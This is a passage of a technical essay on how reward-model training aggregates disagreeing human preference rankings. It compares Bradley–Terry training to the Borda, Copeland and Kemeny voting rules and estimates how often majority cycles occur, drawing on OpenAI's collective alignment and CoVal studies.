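Splitting rankings into pairs works under these assumptions because the chance that a rater puts A above B does not depend on what else is on the list, a property that *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) calls internal consistency. Each pair taken alone therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model. Because the pairs overlap, 36 comparisons from one person contain less information than 36 from different people, but the overlap does not bias the estimates.

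If the raters do not follow the Plackett–Luce model, the choice of loss can change which response comes first. Suppose six of eleven raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other five rank them C, B, A. Training on pairs puts A first, since a 6–5 majority prefers A to each of the others. Fitting the whole rankings puts B first, with a strength of 0.41 against 0.34 for A and 0.25 for C, although no rater ranks B first. This happens because B is never last, and under the Plackett–Luce model a weak response would often come last. In the main eleven-rater example, both methods put B first.

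### Incomplete rankings

Splitting can also give wrong answers when raters do not rank everything. A common practice is to take every pair whose order is known from a partial ranking and weight all these pairs equally. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) reports that the resulting estimate can be inconsistent, meaning it stays wrong even with unlimited data. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports the same problem, but finds that splitting complete rankings does about as well as fitting them whole.

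Partial rankings can bias the result, depending on which part is missing. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, so that 80% of raters prefer A to C. If raters name only their favourite, A gets four-sevenths of the picks and C gets one-seventh. A therefore gets 80% of the picks that go to either A or C, which is correct. But if raters name only the worst response, they choose C 61% of the time and A 10%. A then appears to beat C 85% of the time, and adding more raters will not correct the error.

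Researchers have therefore looked for safer ways to choose the pairs. One option is to compare the item in one chosen position only with the items below it, which *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) calls position-k breaking. For the top position, this uses the same information as asking for a favourite. The 2016 rank-breaking paper's method builds its comparisons around items whose place relative to every other item is known. A developer can also avoid splitting rankings into pairs by calculating the probability of exactly what the rater reported.

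### Several raters, the same responses

If several people judge the same responses, the developer also has to decide what to do with their disagreements before training. There are four common choices, and they lead to different results for the eleven-rater example:

| Treatment of the votes | What remains for training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every label | All 33 pairwise judgments | B, A, C |
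| Take the majority on each pair | A over B, B over C, C over A | Three-way tie |
| Average the positions | One ranking: B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Discard pairs with less than 60% agreement | A over B, B over C | A, B, C |
| Discard pairs with less than 75% agreement | B over C | B above C, A unknown |

These results assume that the reward model can give each response any score. In practice, it also learns from other prompts, which might break the tie or give A a place in the ranking.

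Keeping every label preserves the size of each majority and lets the developer try another rule later. Taking only the majority for each pair discards those sizes, and here it leaves the cycle unresolved. Averaging positions always gives a ranking, but a model trained on that ranking learns only that B is better than A, even though seven of the eleven raters disagree.

Discarding disputed pairs can change the ranking. In the table, the cutoff determines whether A comes first or is left out of the ranking. Discarding also makes a reward model appear more accurate if the developer tests it on the remaining pairs, since those are the ones on which people agree. It also removes the cases where raters want different things, so the model's behaviour in those cases depends on what it learned from other data.

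### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI has since asked much larger groups to rank the same responses. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants also explained their choices, rated suggested criteria for a good response, and could add their own criteria.

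OpenAI wanted to use the rankings to revise the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with the model were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and models used these disagreements to propose changes, which went through internal review before OpenAI's staff made the final decision. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among participants to future research.

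*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turns the participants' criteria into a scoring rubric for each prompt. One version of the rubric keeps nearly all the usable criteria, even when they conflict. For each criterion a response meets, it receives the criterion's average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. This formula is also an aggregation rule, and a different root would give individual suggestions more or less influence. The other version of the rubric keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt and weights them equally.

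To test the rubrics, 982 people each ranked three responses to up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. Of the raters, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. One response was the original favourite. A language model had rewritten the second to meet more of the criteria. It had rewritten the third without seeing the criteria, to make it generally clearer and more helpful.

The researchers compared the rubric scores with people's choices. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of comparisons. The researchers also combined the raters' rankings by averaging each response's position, which is the Borda count. Scores from the full rubrics put 75% of pairs in the same order as this combined ranking, compared with 76% for the shorter rubrics.

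The rubric scores may match the combined ranking more often than they match individual raters (75% versus 60%) only because combining rankings averages out disagreement among raters. Suppose raters split 70–30 on every pair and the combined ranking follows the majority. A score that matches the combined ranking on 75% of pairs will match individual raters 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of the time. Even a score that matched the combined ranking on every pair would match individual raters only 70% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that the rubrics capture something individual raters miss.

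Readers also cannot tell from the figures whether raters disagree by mistake or because they want different things. Agreement of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of people would be satisfied. A pair with a 51–49 split counts as much as one with a 90–10 split. Hitzig and colleagues warn that any single score is a compromise when preferences are divided.

The 75% figure may also depend on which responses were tested. On the original four responses, the rubrics matched the combined ranking on only 61% of pairs (full version) and 58% (short version), even though participants had written their criteria after seeing those responses. In the later test, two of the three responses were attempts to improve on the first. If raters and rubrics both ranked the original last, they would agree on two of the three pairs, and guessing the third would bring average agreement to 83%. The number of raters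 may also matter. The original study had about 17 people per prompt, while the later one could have had up to 140 on average. If the population splits 60–40 on a pair, a random sample of 17 has the wrong majority about 20% of the time, and a sample of 101 about 2%. An unstable combined ranking could therefore explain some of the lower agreement in the original study.

### Other datasets with several responses

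Few public datasets have both several responses and several raters for the same prompt. In PRISM, 1,500 participants chose between responses from 21 language models, but only one person judged each prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people from five countries each chose their favourite of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and their individual choices are public. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already had several raters per prompt, but with only two responses, although the paper calls Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several people judged the same prompts.

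| Dataset | Responses | Raters per prompt | Each rater's answer | Combined result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | Several | 1 | Preferred response | None |
| Community Alignment | 4 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Favourite only | None |
| OpenAI's original study | 4 | About 17 | Ranking | Average positions |
| CoVal validation study | 3 | Up to 140 on average | Ranking | Average positions |

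Asking raters for a favourite is quicker than asking for a ranking, but with four responses it omits their preferences for half the pairs. In the eleven-rater example, a developer who asked only for favourites could count first places, but could not calculate a Borda or Kemeny ranking or find out that a majority preferred C to A.

The choice of responses also limits what rankings can reveal. The Community Alignment researchers sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion. When they asked a model to write four responses together, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build their dataset, and OpenAI also sought varied opinions in its study. Varied responses help to reveal differences between raters, but they probably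 also produce more disagreement than ordinary samples would, so disagreement rates from these datasets may not apply elsewhere.

Later users of a dataset can also lose the overlap between raters. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset covering several countries, uses Community Alignment for comparison but keeps only the prompts that participants wrote themselves, because these were more likely to involve their values. It also separates the data by country, which leaves 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. This is a reasonable way to study national differences, but it leaves out the prepared prompts, which Community Alignment included to show how different people judge the same responses.

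## Which voting rule does training a reward model carry out?

When a developer keeps every label from the eleven raters, training puts the responses in the order B, A, C, which is also their Borda ranking. Bradley–Terry training always ranks responses by Borda count if the reward model can give each response any score and the data cover every pair equally. Real reward models rarely meet either condition exactly, so the voting rule also depends on which responses the developer compares and which scores the model can give.

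### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt. Let P(x, y) be the share of raters who prefer x to y, let r(x) be the score of x, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training minimises

Loss = −Σ P(x, y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over every pair in both orders. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best scores follow the Borda count:

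1. At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response x, this means Σ P(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)), where both sums run over the other responses y.
2. The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of raters, because a Borda score is the number of pairwise votes a response wins. The right side is what the fitted scores predict for the same quantity. Training therefore gets every response's total number of wins right, even when it cannot match the separate votes.
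3. Adding one half to both sides is like comparing x with itself. The right side then equals f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including x. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

In the eleven-rater example, the fitted scores are about 0.12 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.37 for C. Only the differences between scores matter, so the scores are set to add up to zero.

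| Vote | Raters in favour | Number the fitted scores predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 7 | 5.2 |
| B over C | 9 | 7.2 |
| C over A | 6 | 4.2 |

Each prediction is 1.8 votes too low. The errors cancel in the totals because each response wins one of these comparisons and loses another. For example, A is predicted to get 1.8 votes too few against B and 1.8 too many against C, so its predicted total is still correct at 12. But the fitted scores put B above A and A above C, which reverses two of the three majorities.

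The proof assumes that some set of scores minimizes the loss. If every rater prefers B to each other response, no such set exists, because raising B's score always lowers the loss, and the score grows without limit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) deals with this by adding a small penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds a term to f that also increases with the score, so the ranking is still Borda's.

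Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and three colleagues stated the link to Borda in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

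Siththaranjan and colleagues study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users slightly and harms the few who needed it.

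The instructions given to raters can be hidden context too. In a dataset from Anthropic, some raters had to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Training a single reward model on both sets of labels combines them as if they came from two groups of voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, and found that the range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Lowering the scores of responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

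The language model's behaviour depends on its original probabilities and the strength of training, as well as the reward model's scores. Under ideal conditions, the final training step multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly the developer trains towards high scores. If the language model started with equal probabilities for A, B and C, it would produce B 41% of the time with β = 1 and 78% of the time with β = 10. A small Borda lead, 13 points to 12, can therefore become a large difference in behaviour. But if the model started with probabilities of 60% for A and 20% for each of the others, A would still be its most common answer at β = 1. The same holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because it minimises the same loss with the scores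 written in terms of the model's own probabilities.

### Majority labels and single labels

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments keep only the majority's choice for each pair, treating the size of the majority as noise. P(x, y) then becomes 1 if the majority prefers x and 0 if it prefers y, so the left side of the equation in step 1 counts majority wins, and the scores follow the Copeland ranking instead. In the eleven-rater example, each response wins once, so training gives all three the same score.

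*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda can reject a Condorcet winner. Each pair usually gets only one label, so every vote share is 0 or 1 and ordinary training already ranks by Copeland. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, it therefore gets the highest score. The proof again assumes that the loss has a minimum. That assumption fails whenever the labels form a clear ranking, but adding the same small penalty fixes the problem.

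The weakness of the explanation is that it concerns the winner among the labels, which need not be the winner among the people who might have given them. Take the earlier variant in which six raters rank the responses A, B, C and five rank them B, C, A, so that A is the Condorcet winner. The developer now asks one randomly chosen rater about each pair:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A wins both its comparisons | 30% |
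| B wins both its comparisons | 45% |
| The labels form a cycle and all scores are equal | 25% |

B wins more often than A because all eleven raters prefer B to C, so B needs only one label to favor it by chance, while A needs two.

The chances change if one person labels all three pairs by ranking the responses, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. The labels then cannot form a cycle, and the scores reproduce that person's ranking. This voting rule is called random dictatorship, because one randomly chosen person decides the result for each prompt. A comes first with probability 6/11, or about 55%.

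Reward models also do not learn each prompt separately. Suppose thousands of similar prompts each have one label per pair of answers, and the model scores the same kinds of answer alike on all of them. About 6/11 of the labels will favour the A-type answer over the B-type answer, and the labels for the other pairs will likewise match the vote shares of the whole population. Training then ranks by Borda again, and B wins. One label per pair gives Copeland only if the model can fit each prompt's labels separately.

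Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, since it results from the cost of labels. They recommend taking majorities when a developer can afford several raters for each pair. But a small panel's majority can easily differ from the population's. If the population splits 6/11 to 5/11, the majority among eleven randomly chosen raters matches the population's only about 62% of the time.

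### The choice of responses to compare

The Borda score that training uses is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response to a randomly chosen comparison response. The usual Borda count assumes that all responses appear equally often, but developers often sample responses from a language model, which produces some far more often than others.

How often each response appears in the comparisons can change the winner. In the eleven-rater example, A does better than B head to head, but B does much better against C than A does. B therefore gets the highest score if C makes up more than 3/11 (27%) of the comparison responses, and A does if C makes up less. If all three appear equally often, C's share is a third and B wins. If a developer noticed that C was a poor answer and sampled fewer like it, A could win even though no rater had changed their mind.

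Developers may also choose the pairs on purpose, for instance to collect more labels on close calls. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a more general result that covers this case. When no set of scores can match all the vote shares, training finds the closest match, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. With three responses, the error in each pair's vote share is inversely proportional to the number of labels for that pair. If A against B had twice as many labels and the same 7–4 split, A would come first.

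Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the model also produces A′, a slightly worse version of A, and every rater ranks it directly below A:

| Response | Borda score without A′ | With A′, everyone prefers A to A′ | With A′, raters split evenly between A and A′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 23 | 17.5 |
| B | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| A′ | | 12 | 17.5 |

The winner changes from B to A, partly because A gains eleven votes against its own copy. But the last column shows that B would lose even without those votes, because it now faces two opponents that seven of the eleven raters prefer to it.

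When everyone prefers A to A′, the fitted scores are 0.63 for A, 0.04 for B, −0.24 for C and −0.43 for A′. The largest gap is between A and its near-copy A′, because training treats eleven slight preferences the same as eleven strong ones.

In 2025, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a method meant to remove this effect. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the developer places the responses in a space where distance measures how different they are. Each response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Responses that are close together split a region between them, so adding a copy of a response takes weight from the original and leaves the other responses' weights unchanged.

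In the example, suppose B and C each get a third of the space and A and A′ each get a sixth. If raters split evenly between the copies, the weighted scores are again 13 for B and 12 for A, on the scale of the original count, and B wins. But if everyone prefers A to A′, A's weighted score is 14.75 and it still beats B. The method's guarantee does not cover that case, because it holds only if vote shares change slightly when a response changes slightly. That condition would fail if all the raters noticed the same small mistake.

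The weights also depend entirely on the measure of distance. Suppose the developer's measure treats the original A and C as very similar, perhaps because they share most of their words. B might then get half the space, and A and C a quarter each. The weighted scores become 12.9 for A and 12.5 for B, so A wins even with no copies present. A measure based on shared words would also treat two sentences that differ only by the word "not" as similar, though they say opposite things, so a poor measure could easily do more harm than the copies. The method makes the result depend on which responses count as similar instead of how many copies there are, and the developer can't determine similarity from raters' votes.

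### Reward models that cannot give every response any score

So far each response has had its own free score. A real reward model calculates all its scores with the same parameters, which lets it score responses that no rater has seen. Sharing parameters also means that changing one score changes others.

The simplest case is a linear reward model, which describes each response by a list of numbers called features and multiplies each feature by a fixed weight. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that a model with a single feature can put three responses in only two of the six possible orders. Suppose the only feature is length, and A has 300 words, B 200 and C 100. The model can rank longer responses higher or lower, but B always comes second. Trained on the eleven raters' votes, it gives each hundred words about 0.25 points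 and ranks the responses A, B, C. The loss and the votes are the same as before, but the result is Kemeny's ranking instead of Borda's. This is a coincidence of the lengths, because if A had been the middle one in length, the model would have had to put it second.

A linear model can even reverse a preference that every rater shares. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this can happen under Bradley–Terry training and under any other loss in a broad family of convex losses. Their construction has six responses in three close pairs. To see it at work, let seven raters rank them X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z, and let four rank them Z′, Z, Y′, Y, X′, X. The two groups disagree about every pair except one, since all eleven prefer Z′ to Z. With the features below, training gives the first feature a weight of about 0.33 and the second about 0.09:

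| Response | Features | Score after linear training | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2, 1 | 0.74 | 35 |
| X′ | 1.9, 1 | 0.71 | 32 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 0.42 | 29 |
| Y′ | 0.9, 1 | 0.38 | 26 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 16 |
| Z′ | −0.1, 0.05 | −0.03 | 27 |

The trained model scores Z above Z′, although all eleven raters prefer Z′. If the model could score each option independently, it would have put Z′ far above Z, because Borda never reverses a unanimous preference.

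With weights of 1 and 4, the features produce exactly the order that the seven raters chose. (Ge and colleagues' proof gives different weights for this step, which do not work, but the error is easy to correct and the theorem stands.) But putting Z′ above Z requires the second weight to be more than twice the first. The gap between Y and Z would then be more than three times the gap between X and Y, while both of those votes were 7–4 and so fit best with gaps of equal size. Z and Z′ have such similar features that their comparison has little effect on the weights, even with a vote of 11–0, so the fourteen divided pairs largely determine the result.

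Taking majorities before training helps only partly. Ge and colleagues show that a linear model trained on majority labels returns the majority's ranking whenever the majorities form a ranking the model can express. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats an 11–0 vote the same as a 6–5 vote, so when the features force it to overrule some majority, it may overrule a unanimous one.

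Their remedy, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from first place down. It considers only orders that a linear model can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such an order, it picks the one with the most majority wins. It then keeps that choice fixed and fills each later place in the same way. For the six responses above, it returns X, X′, Y, Y′, Z′, Z. Each step involves solving a set of small linear programs, so the calculation is fast.

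This rule respects unanimous preferences and the majority ranking where possible, and a response that most raters rank first always wins. But the guarantees assume that some linear model could produce each rater's own ranking. The developer also has to know which response the majority prefers in every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ordinary preference data has only a few comparisons from each person, so it can only provide estimates of these.

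Some developers build a linear reward model by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. Developers often train the other layers too, but richer models do not automatically avoid the problem. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the theorem to scores that are polynomials of limited degree in the features. The same work found that unanimous preferences are preserved if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space, but majority preferences may not be. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reports that this work also shows that suitable weights on the comparisons can protect both kinds of preference. To use these remedies, the developer needs control over which comparisons to collect or how much each one counts.

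Like Arrow's theorem, these results show that failures occur for some data, but they don't measure how common failures are. Unanimity is rare among real raters. Halpern and colleagues defend the test by arguing that every standard voting rule passes it, so a method that fails it ignores the clearest evidence votes can give.

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a set of votes is from anything a linear model can express. They add a separate correction to each response's score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow. The corrections cannot be used for new responses, so a second version of the method also aims to make the linear part accurate without them. On a dataset of real annotators' judgments, its linear part violated 16% fewer majority and unanimous preferences than ordinary linear Bradley–Terry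 training. This modest improvement is in the scores, not in the behaviour of a language model trained on them.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One is the information lost when the features fail to distinguish responses that raters judge differently. The other is the part of the votes that no set of scores could match because the votes form cycles. If a model's features did not distinguish A from C, the only result left to fit would be that B wins 13 of its 22 votes, and there would be no cycle. More detailed features that separate A from C reduce the first kind of error but expose the second.

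In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features. Cycles alone are unlikely to explain this. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, adding features cannot raise the lowest possible error, because the model can still produce the same scores as one with fewer features. The best number of features in these tests presumably also reflects limited data or limited flexibility. Removing features can hide a cycle, but it does not resolve the disagreement among the raters.

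### Losses that imitate other voting rules

If the loss determines the voting rule, a developer could try to choose the rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes one loss meant to reproduce Kemeny and another meant to reproduce Copeland. Both losses are smooth, so developers can minimise them with the gradient methods they already use.

For a label that prefers x to y, the Kemeny loss is

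σ(−(r(x) − r(y))/τ),

where τ is a small positive number. It is close to 0 if x scores well above y and close to 1 if x scores well below. Added up over all the labels, it approximates the number of pairwise judgments that the scores contradict, which is the total Kendall tau distance. Bradley–Terry training penalises a badly wrong pair more and more as the gap grows, but here the penalty for any one label never exceeds 1. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks to zero, the best scores give a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest thing to one that the reward model can express.

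When the scores can take any value, τ does not need to be small, because dividing every score by τ only changes the scale. The loss equals the average number of contradicted judgments in rankings drawn from a Plackett–Luce model with those scores. This average cannot be lower than the Kemeny minimum, which is 12 in the eleven-rater example, and the loss approaches 12 as the scores move further apart in the order A, B, C.

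The minimum is still hard to reach, because finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard and a smooth loss does not change that. Gradient descent can settle on scores that no small change improves, even though a very different order would do better. Stopping too early can also produce Borda's ranking instead. If the eleven-rater example starts with equal scores, the first step changes them in proportion to each response's total majority margin, which is 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C, so the responses start out in Borda's order. A overtakes B only after C has fallen well behind, so a developer who stopped before then would get Borda's rule, which they were trying to replace.

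The Copeland loss gives credit, up to a limit, for scoring a pair in the labeled order, and penalizes large gaps between the two scores. An and colleagues prove that the best scores for a single pair always agree with the majority, but they do not prove that the combined loss over all pairs produces the Copeland ranking. The theorem that mentions Copeland's count applies it to the learned scores, counting how many others each response outscores, so the theorem holds for any set of scores, regardless of the raters' preferences.

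In the eleven-rater example, each label contributes separately to the loss, so the 9–2 vote for B over C has more influence than the 6–5 vote for C over A. With a heavy penalty on gaps between scores, the scores stay small and follow Borda's order, B, A, C. With a very light penalty, they follow Kemeny's order, A, B, C. Copeland's rule instead gives a three-way tie, which a developer can get by reducing each pair's votes to the majority choice before ordinary training.

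An and colleagues tested both losses on artificial votes over five, seven or nine options, fitting a separate score to each option. When they mixed groups with different preferences, Bradley–Terry training often missed the Condorcet winner. Training with the Kemeny loss always found it, and training with the Copeland loss found it when the majorities were not too close. These results support the claim that changing the loss can make training respect majorities, but they cannot show that the Copeland loss reproduces Copeland's rule, because Kemeny's rule also puts a Condorcet winner first. The tests did not involve a language model or real raters, and either loss might behave quite differently with shared parameters and a few labels per prompt.

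## How often do majority cycles occur in practice?

The eleven-rater example contains a cycle by design. The more often real raters produce cycles, the more a developer should worry about them. The measured frequency depends on how a cycle is defined.

With three responses and no ties, a cycle exists exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With four responses, there can be both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Suppose all eleven raters put a new response, D, above A, B and C. D is then the Condorcet winner, although A, B and C still form a cycle. Without ties, the lack of a Condorcet winner always implies a cycle. Every response then loses to some other, so moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to a response already visited, which completes a cycle.

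A developer who wants only the best response needs only a Condorcet winner, which can exist even when other responses form a cycle. But a reward model has to score every response, so any cycle forces it to contradict some majority. Writers often confuse having no Condorcet winner with having a cycle. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020), for example, first defines the Condorcet paradox as every candidate losing to some other candidate, and later as any cycle.

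Ties can leave raters without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Four raters can never produce a majority cycle among three responses, because a majority requires three votes, or 75%, and a three-way cycle is impossible when every majority exceeds two-thirds. But if they rank the responses at random, ties leave them without a Condorcet winner 56% of the time. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) reports more generally that Condorcet winners are markedly rarer with an even number of voters, though the gap closes as the number of voters grows.

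### Random rankings

Three raters who each choose one of the six rankings of three responses can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each result needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six. A rater's ranking can agree with at most two of the three results, so each rater must agree with exactly two and reject a different one. The three rankings must be ABC, BCA and CAB. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the raters and six more for the opposite cycle, so 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) are cyclic.

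With five raters the figure is 6.9%, and with very many it approaches 8.8%. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the exact limit. The chance that three options have a Condorcet winner is 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 91.2%. They also give formulas for more options and prove that the chance keeps falling as options are added:

| Number of options | No Condorcet winner, very many random raters |
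| --- | --- |
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 6 | 31.5% |

With four responses, the chance of at least one cycle is between 17.5% and 35%. The lower bound is the chance that no response beats every other by majority, which can only happen if there is a cycle. The upper bound is the sum of the chances for the four possible sets of three responses, each of which has an 8.8% chance of forming a cycle.

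These figures depend on what "random" means. If every way of dividing a large group among the six rankings is equally likely, the probability of a cycle among three options is 1/16, or 6.25%, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012). Cycles are more likely when all three pairwise votes are nearly tied, because each vote then behaves like a separate coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that near-ties also make Condorcet winners much rarer when there are many options. Several samples from one language model may well be close in quality, so near-ties could matter to developers.

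### More responses, not more raters

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three raters each rank all n responses independently, with the probabilities of the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each response a positive strength. The strengths must stay between two fixed positive limits, however many responses there are. Then

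P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and the limits on the strengths. If all strengths are equal, so that every ranking is equally likely, the same constants work for any number of raters.

A majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. For example, 300 equally strong responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three. Three random raters have a 1/18 chance of producing a cycle in each group, and the groups are independent, so the chance of at least one cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 99.7%. Unequal strengths make a cycle less likely in each group, but the chance of at least one still approaches 100% as the number of groups grows. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 in each group, the chance of a cycle in one group falls to 2.5%, but the chance of at least one among the hundred groups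 is still 92%.

In this result, cycles become more common as the number of responses grows, although Dong and colleagues describe the increase as happening "as the annotator pool grows". When the responses differ in strength, adding raters eventually makes cycles disappear. Even when three responses are equally strong, adding raters only raises the chance of a cycle from 5.6% to 8.8%.

The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero as the number of responses, n, grows, but much more slowly. With three raters it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and with eleven in proportion to 1/n^(5/6). Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, established such rates for equally likely rankings, and Liu and colleagues extended them, up to logarithmic factors, to responses of unequal strength. Three raters ranking 300 responses at random will almost certainly produce a cycle, but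 they still have a Condorcet winner about 15% of the time.

The theorem is a weaker warning for developers than it first appears. Under it, a 2–1 cycle among three poor responses counts the same as a cycle among the best. It also concerns the majorities in a small panel, and the population that the panel represents may have no cycle. Developers usually ask people to rank fewer than ten responses, not hundreds. The theorem also assumes independence, but real raters tend to treat similar responses alike, so a hundred groups of similar responses do not provide a hundred separate chances of a cycle.

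### What a score can match

Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, a reward model can score the majority's preferred response higher in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The size of each majority doesn't matter.

In the earlier variant, six raters rank the responses A, B, C and five rank them B, C, A. There is no cycle, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C put every pair in the majority's order. But those scores do not match the vote margins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A scores higher than B, then A must beat C by more than B does, yet A beats C by 6–5 and B beats C by 11–0. Ordinary training on all the votes would put B first, even though a majority prefers A to B.

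The absence of cycles therefore guarantees that suitable scores exist, but not that training will find them.

### Structured opinions

A common objection to these calculations is that real people do not rank at random. Shared opinions usually make cycles less likely, but some patterns of opinion make them more likely. If each of the three rankings in the eleven-rater example is held by a third of a large population, almost any large sample will contain a cycle. Sauermann shows that some distributions of rankings make Condorcet winners much rarer than random rankings do.

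The best-known structure that rules out cycles is single-peaked preferences. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on one line so that each rater likes the options less and less going away from their favourite in either direction. Raters may have different favourites, but the same line must work for all of them. The earlier raters who disagreed only about the ideal length are an example.

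For a given order of four options along a line, only 8 of the 24 possible rankings meet this condition, and for nine options only 256 of 362,880 do. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) tested 6,000 profiles, each with 30 rankings of 15 options, built from sports results, music charts, and rankings of cities, countries and universities. Only 1.3% were single-peaked, and nearly all of those came from boxing rankings that barely changed from week to week.

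Preferences can prevent cycles even when they don't fit a line exactly. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, studied surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries and found that voters rarely ranked the party in the middle of the left–right scale last. In the Netherlands in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties. Two of the majorities had margins of only 8 and 15 respondents, but random resampling still rarely produced a cycle, because few people held the ranking needed to reverse majorities in a way that creates one.

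A majority cycle can occur even when most raters' rankings fit a single line. In the eleven-rater example, nine of the raters (82%) fit a line with B in the middle, and there is still a cycle.

### Counts in real rankings

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in public elections and online polls. Together with the two collections above, their counts give a wide range:

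| Data | Profiles | Typical size | No Condorcet winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 options, 48,475 voters | 0% |
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 options, 70,794 voters | 0.4% |
| National election surveys | 253 | Up to 9 options, 1,730 respondents | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 options, 5,125 voters | 1.3% |
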